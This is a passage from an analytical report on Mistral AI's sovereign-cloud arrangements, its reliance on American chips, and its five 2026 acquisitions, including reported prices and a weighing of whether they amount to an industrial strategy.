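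| Mistral's European service | Mistral and its subcontractors | Possibly | The client has to move |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft | Yes | The client has to move |

Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) states that most of the company's customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. Customers with their own data centres have the most protection, while those using an American cloud have much less, even though the model is French.

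Numspot belongs to French shareholders including Dassault Systèmes, Bouygues Telecom and Banque des Territoires (part of the Caisse des Dépôts), according to LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026). In September it announced a service that runs Mistral's models for public bodies and regulated companies. Boero (2026) reports in *Mistral et Numspot s'allient pour une intelligence artificielle* that the partners have begun to seek SecNumCloud status for the service. SecNumCloud, the French state's security qualification for cloud services, requires protection against non-European laws, among other things.

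Mistral's own European service doesn't guarantee that all client data stays in Europe. Clients pay 10 per cent more for a guarantee that the model processes their requests in the EU or in nearby countries such as Norway and Switzerland. According to Mistral AI's *Regional inference*, Mistral may still handle account settings, access keys, billing and usage data elsewhere. Some subcontractors may also receive limited data outside the region. Clients who don't choose a region get no commitment about location.

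The European service is also too limited for some engineering work. It doesn't support Mistral's ready-made agents or file storage, and the regional guarantee lapses if a client's work depends on an unsupported feature. It does support function calling (also known as tool calling), so a carmaker could build its own agent, send it crash designs through the service and keep the physics model in its own building.

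Mistral itself may also be partly subject to American jurisdiction. It has an office in San Francisco and serves customers from data centres in the United States, so an American court might decide that it has to comply with an order. Mistral could contest this under European law. It also lets clients hold the encryption keys for stored data, which reduces what it could hand over, but data normally has to be decrypted before a model can process it.

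### What a client gains when the chips are American

Running open weights on its own servers solves most of a manufacturer's day-to-day problems. Its unreleased designs stay on those servers, so no provider has them to hand over. American authorities could still demand data from the manufacturer directly if it does business in the United States, as BMW and Airbus do, but it would know about the demand and could contest it in court.

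The client can also keep working if a supplier withdraws. A carmaker that used Anthropic's Fable 5 to prepare simulations would have lost the model for 18 days in June 2026, while one that ran a Mistral model on its own Nvidia servers would have been unaffected. In the July interview with Reuters, Microsoft's president Brad Smith said the partnership with Mistral would give Europeans "continuous and assured access". Microsoft can't guarantee this, because it has to obey American export orders, as Anthropic did. A client with a copy of the weights on its own server can keep using the model without such a guarantee.

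Open weights benefit even clients that use a cloud. If Numspot shut down or Microsoft raised its prices, these clients could run the same model elsewhere and keep their adaptations and tests. The move might take days or weeks. Replacing a closed model would mean repeating much of the adaptation and testing with a different one.

Mistral and its clients still depend on American chips. Bergqvist told Reuters that it was important to "maintain access and do not compromise your kind of supply chain", a standard Mistral does not yet meet for chips. Data-centre operators tend to replace AI servers after about five or six years, so a manufacturer that bought its hardware in 2026 could probably run its models into the early 2030s if American sales stopped. It could keep designing cars, but it would have trouble adding capacity or running much larger models. A cutoff would affect Mistral sooner, because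 it needs tens of thousands of new GPUs for the data centres it has promised.

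## Whether Mistral's acquisitions form an industrial plan

Mistral bought five companies between February and November 2026. Only Emmi worked on industrial engineering, but Mistral almost certainly paid more for it than for the other four combined. The purchases therefore look like an industrial plan in terms of spending, although the number of deals outside industrial engineering suggests something broader.

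### Five purchases in nine months

Mistral first bought Koyeb, a cloud company from Boulogne-Billancourt, just outside Paris. Koyeb's platform is "serverless", which means a developer hands over a program and the platform finds a machine to run it, adding machines when demand rises and releasing them when it falls. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, reports that programs can start in under 200 milliseconds. Fast starts are valuable with GPUs because an idle GPU costs its owner almost as much as a busy one. They would also suit surrogate models, which engineers may use heavily for an hour and then not at all until the next day.

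Reuters' *France's AI company Mistral buys cloud service startup Koyeb* (17 February 2026) reports that Koyeb had 13 employees and three co-founders. Mistral described the deal as a step towards "a full-stack AI champion". Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, quotes Koyeb as expecting its platform to become a core part of Mistral Compute, Mistral's cloud. Koyeb planned to concentrate on running trained models and on sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent can run code without affecting anything else. It also planned to focus on customers with its more expensive plans. French Tech Journal's *Breaking Down Mistral AI's Bargain Acquihire Of Koyeb* treats the deal as an acquihire, a purchase made mainly to hire the staff.

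The purchase of Emmi followed in May and brought Mistral 30 to 35 people and Emmi's surrogate models. Mensch said the deal made Mistral "the partner of choice for manufacturers in high-stakes sectors", according to Mistral AI. Startupbusiness quotes Brandstetter making a larger claim, that Mistral aimed to become the world's first major AI laboratory dedicated to production and engineering.

Four months later Mistral bought Pimento, an advertising start-up whose software turns a brief, a brand's visual identity and data from past campaigns into advertising images and short animations. Its founders had launched it in Paris in October 2022 as a tool for moodboards, the collages that designers use to agree on a look. Pimento says it works with more than 180 brands, according to Dina (2026), *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026*.

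Kitson (2026), in *Mistral makes third acquisition of 2026*, concluded that Mistral was entering the online marketing campaign business. Mistral, however, said that Pimento's staff would join its engineering and product teams to work on Vibe, its AI assistant, and one of the founders said that they would improve the user experience. A person familiar with the deal told the French news site L'Informé that Mistral cared more about the developers' skills than about Pimento's customers. Mistral probably wanted people who had made an AI tool pleasant to use, and it has announced no plans for an advertising business.

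In October, Mistral bought New Material, a studio that designs software with its clients. The studio announced the deal as an acquisition, and FrenchWeb counted it as Mistral's fourth of the year. New Material says it has six years of experience in fields including cars, retail, law and health care. Its staff now form a team called Solutions Design, which builds tools with Mistral's clients and tells the product developers what those clients need. The companies did not disclose the price or the number of staff.

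FrenchWeb uses the example of a legal department to explain why Mistral needs such a team. A model can summarise a contract, but somebody has to decide which documents each lawyer may see, how to find the clause behind an answer, and who approves a change. If several clients need the same function, Mistral can build it once and give it to all of them. This would reduce custom work per client, which is one of the main threats to Mistral's margins.

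SkipLabs joined Mistral in early November with six engineers. Its founder, Julien Verlaguet, used to work at Meta. The company specialised in tools that check programs for errors, including type systems, which reject a program that tries to add a date to a price, and static analysis, which examines a program without running it. SkipLabs had also built Skipper, an agent that writes the server side of an application from written instructions. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral rachète SkipLabs et crée une équipe dédiée aux langages* (2026) reports that the engineers will form a new team called Language.

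The SkipLabs team's job is to make AI-written code more reliable. According to LeMagIT's *IA agentique et programmation réactive* (2026), Mistral wants tools that validate and test such code before developers see it. A human programmer can work out what a vague error message means, but an agent needs messages precise enough to act on and checks fast enough to repeat at every step. Mistral has not said which products will include this work or when. SkipLabs seems to have been its last purchase before early December.

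### What Mistral paid

Mistral has not published an exact price for any of the five acquisitions, so the figures in the table come from press reports. The figure for Koyeb is an estimated valuation, and the range for Emmi covers the two most specific estimates.

| Company | Announced | People joining | Reported price | Price per person | Share of Mistral's latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
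| Koyeb | February 2026 | 16 | €24.3 million | €1.5 million | 0.2% |
| Emmi | May 2026 | 30–35 | €300–330 million | €9–11 million | 2.6–2.8% |
| Pimento | September 2026 | Not given | €12.7 million | Unknown | 0.06% |
| New Material | October 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| SkipLabs | November 2026 | 6 | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |

Emmi accounts for about nine-tenths of the known total, and the missing prices are unlikely to change that share much. SkipLabs had raised only $8 million before its sale. Even at €11 million per person, the top of the range for Emmi, SkipLabs's six engineers would have cost €66 million. New Material would then have had to cost around €200 million for the other four companies together to match Emmi's price, which is hard to believe for a design studio.

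Emmi cost roughly six or seven times as much per person as Koyeb, but that was close to Mistral's own valuation per employee. Investors had valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, and it had about 1,000 employees in May 2026, which comes to about €11.7 million each. This crude comparison makes the deal look better than it was, because Mistral had annualised revenue of more than $400 million, while Emmi, at seventeen months old, presumably had very little.

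Emmi's high price is also an imperfect measure of how much Mistral cared about engineering, because part of the difference from Koyeb's price may come from the sellers' bargaining positions. Emmi's investors could have waited for its next funding round, while Koyeb's owners may have had weaker alternatives.

L'Informé put the price of Pimento at about €3.8 million, while Sifted put it at €12.7 million. The figures probably differ because Sifted's includes the shares Mistral issued, while L'Informé's is close to the cash payment alone. According to Kitson, who cites Konsulteer, Mistral paid €3.6 million in cash for 48 per cent of Pimento and issued 244,786 new shares of its own for the rest.

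These terms also imply that the two groups of sellers got different deals. Those who took cash received €75,000 for each per cent of Pimento. If the shares were worth the remaining €9.1 million, those who took shares received about €175,000 for each per cent. Some of this gap could be explained by a rise in the value of Mistral's shares after the two sides agreed terms. Another likely reason is that Mistral offered better terms to the people it wanted to keep and bought out outside investors with cash. The reports do not identify which sellers took cash and which took shares.

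### Paying in shares

At the time of the Emmi deal, Mistral was rumoured to have paid most of the price in its own shares. Paying in shares saves cash but leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

Suppose, for illustration, that Mistral paid €300 million for Emmi, with €100 million in cash and €200 million in new shares at the €11.7 billion valuation. Emmi's owners would have received about 1.7 per cent of Mistral. Paying partly in shares would have saved Mistral €200 million in cash, equal to nearly an eighth of its 2025 funding round, and it could spend that money on data centres.

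At the price of the September funding round, the 1.7 per cent would have been worth about €300 million, and the whole package about €400 million. To raise the same €200 million in September, Mistral would have had to sell only about 1.1 per cent. In hindsight, shares were an expensive way to pay. But Mistral could not be sure in May that its value would rise, and if it had fallen, Emmi's sellers would have shared the loss.

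Shares can also help to keep staff. Buyers often give founders and researchers their shares over several years, so that anyone who leaves early loses part of them. Even without this condition, shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, which gives the owner a reason to stay and help raise their value. Keeping staff matters more at Emmi than at most companies because much of what Mistral bought was the team's skill in training models. If half the researchers left, Mistral would still have the models but would struggle to improve them.

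The shares have a limited effect on keeping staff because many of them probably went to investors, who do not work for Mistral. For example, Serena, a venture capital firm that backed Emmi, was also among the sellers of Koyeb, according to the legal directory Chambers, so it sold stakes in two companies to Mistral in about three months. Any Mistral shares that Serena received give Emmi's physicists in Linz no reason to stay. A stock-market listing would weaken the effect further, since employees could then sell their shares and leave.

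### Forge, Vibe and Helsing

Mistral made three other moves towards business and government clients that help to put the purchases in context:

- **February 2025:** Mistral and the defence company Helsing announced an alliance to develop AI that helps military equipment interpret its surroundings and communicate with its operators.
- **17 March 2026:** Mistral launched Forge, which lets clients train models on their own data.
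- **28 May 2026:** Mistral renamed its chatbot, Le Chat, as Vibe and turned it into an agent for office work and programming.

Forge is useful to manufacturers, but a bank or a ministry with a large archive can use it in much the same way. The Helsing alliance is closer to industry, since Helsing makes drones, but it concerns what a machine does in use, while Emmi's models help engineers design the machine. The alliance also came more than a year before Mistral bought Emmi, so it is weak evidence that Mistral was planning to move into simulation.

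Mistral's renaming of Le Chat to Vibe is more relevant to the later purchases. Vibe was originally the name of a coding tool, dated December 2025 in Mistral's news feed. With the renaming, Mistral combined its assistants for office staff and programmers in one product. Pimento's staff went to work on Vibe, and SkipLabs' expertise would be most useful in Vibe's coding agents. Mistral presented the new Vibe at the same event as its industrial engineering product, so it was pursuing both at once.

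### An industrial company or a general supplier?

Mistral may have made the five purchases because it is turning into an industrial company, with Emmi at its centre and the others in support. Or it may be becoming a general supplier of AI to large organisations, with manufacturers as one group of clients among several. One way to test these explanations is to ask whether each purchase would still make sense if all of Mistral's clients were manufacturers, or if none were.

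| Purchase | Sensible with only manufacturers as clients? | Sensible with no manufacturers as clients? |
|---|---|---|
| Koyeb | Yes | Yes |
| Emmi | Yes | No |
| Pimento | Hardly | Yes |
| New Material | Yes | Yes |
| SkipLabs | Partly | Yes |

Koyeb and New Material fit both explanations. Engineers using a crash model need computing infrastructure and a convenient interface, as do lawyers using a model that reads contracts. New Material has worked with the car industry, and FrenchWeb mentions engineering design offices alongside legal and sales departments as places where AI is hard to introduce.

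SkipLabs has a weaker link to manufacturing. An agent that prepares simulations has to write scripts to run the solver, and a good type system can catch a script that confuses millimetres with metres if the program records the units. The type system would not catch a load applied in the wrong direction. Mistral has not mentioned engineering as a reason for the purchase, and the market for checking ordinary business software is far larger.

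That leaves Emmi and Pimento as the only purchases that are clear evidence for or against an industrial plan, and both are weaker evidence than they look. Pimento cost very little, and a mainly industrial company could still want a better assistant for its clients' office staff. The purchase shows that Mistral has interests outside industry, but not how important they are.

The size of the Emmi deal is better evidence, but only in comparison with Mistral's other acquisitions. Mistral put the cost of its data centres in France and Sweden at €4 billion, at least twelve times what it paid for Emmi. Judged by its largest investment, Mistral was becoming a cloud company. FW.MEDIA took roughly this view in September, when it argued that Mistral was changing its line of business by building infrastructure.

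Mistral's website also suggests that the company is a general supplier. In September it listed four main products: Studio for building agents, Forge, Vibe and Mistral's cloud. Manufacturing was one of four client industries, along with finance, government, and energy and utilities. The three specialities listed were coding, documents and speech, but not physics AI, although Mistral had bought Emmi four months earlier. Mistral may have left it out only because it had no finished physics model to advertise until Crashtral in December.

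The second explanation therefore fits better. Mistral is using acquisitions to become a general enterprise supplier, and engineering is the speciality it has paid the most for. Kitson reached a similar view after the Pimento deal, describing Mistral as a supplier of business tools that no longer wanted only to build models for others to deploy. This explanation is compatible with the commercial case for buying Emmi, because a general supplier can still serve manufacturers well, but it is harder to reconcile with Brandstetter's description of a laboratory dedicated to production and engineering.

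The purchases fit less well with the sceptics' suspicion that Mistral is making scattered attempts to find a market. Koyeb's staff joined the cloud business, Pimento's joined Vibe and New Material's joined client projects, all of which already existed. Even Emmi strengthened existing work, since Mistral says it was already extending its own models to physics. The purchases also count against the idea of a retreat, because three of the five strengthened products and services that compete directly with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies sell assistants and coding agents, and FrenchWeb notes that both are investing in the same kind of client work as New Material's.

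The purchases support European sovereignty unevenly. Koyeb helps Mistral run a European cloud, and Emmi gives manufacturers a European supplier of physics models. A more pleasant assistant and better-checked code would help indirectly by making Mistral more competitive, but few manufacturers would feel much less dependent on the United States because of them.

Mistral may also have bought these companies without a detailed plan. Four of the five deals seem to have been small, and a fast-growing company may buy a good team when one becomes available. Serena's part in both Koyeb and Emmi suggests that personal contacts may have influenced the choice. Mistral could have had a clear idea of the business it wanted and still have picked the companies opportunistically.

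### Further deals

Mistral's managers do not seem to have said publicly what they want to buy next or how much they would spend. They have mostly explained the purpose of each purchase. In February Mistral called Koyeb its "first acquisition", which at most hinted that others would follow.

24matins reports that Mensch said at Davos that Mistral aimed to list on the stock market rather than be sold. A listing would make it easier for Mistral to buy companies with shares, because sellers could see what the shares were worth and eventually sell them. Mistral can also pay cash, since it raised €3 billion in September, though it will spend much of that on data centres.

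The most obvious gap in Mistral's engineering product is the step from a CAD drawing to a simulation, which the company and Nvidia were still working to automate in October. The industrial explanation would look much stronger if Mistral bought a company that makes meshing or design software. Another purchase aimed at Vibe or coding would make Emmi look more like an exception.
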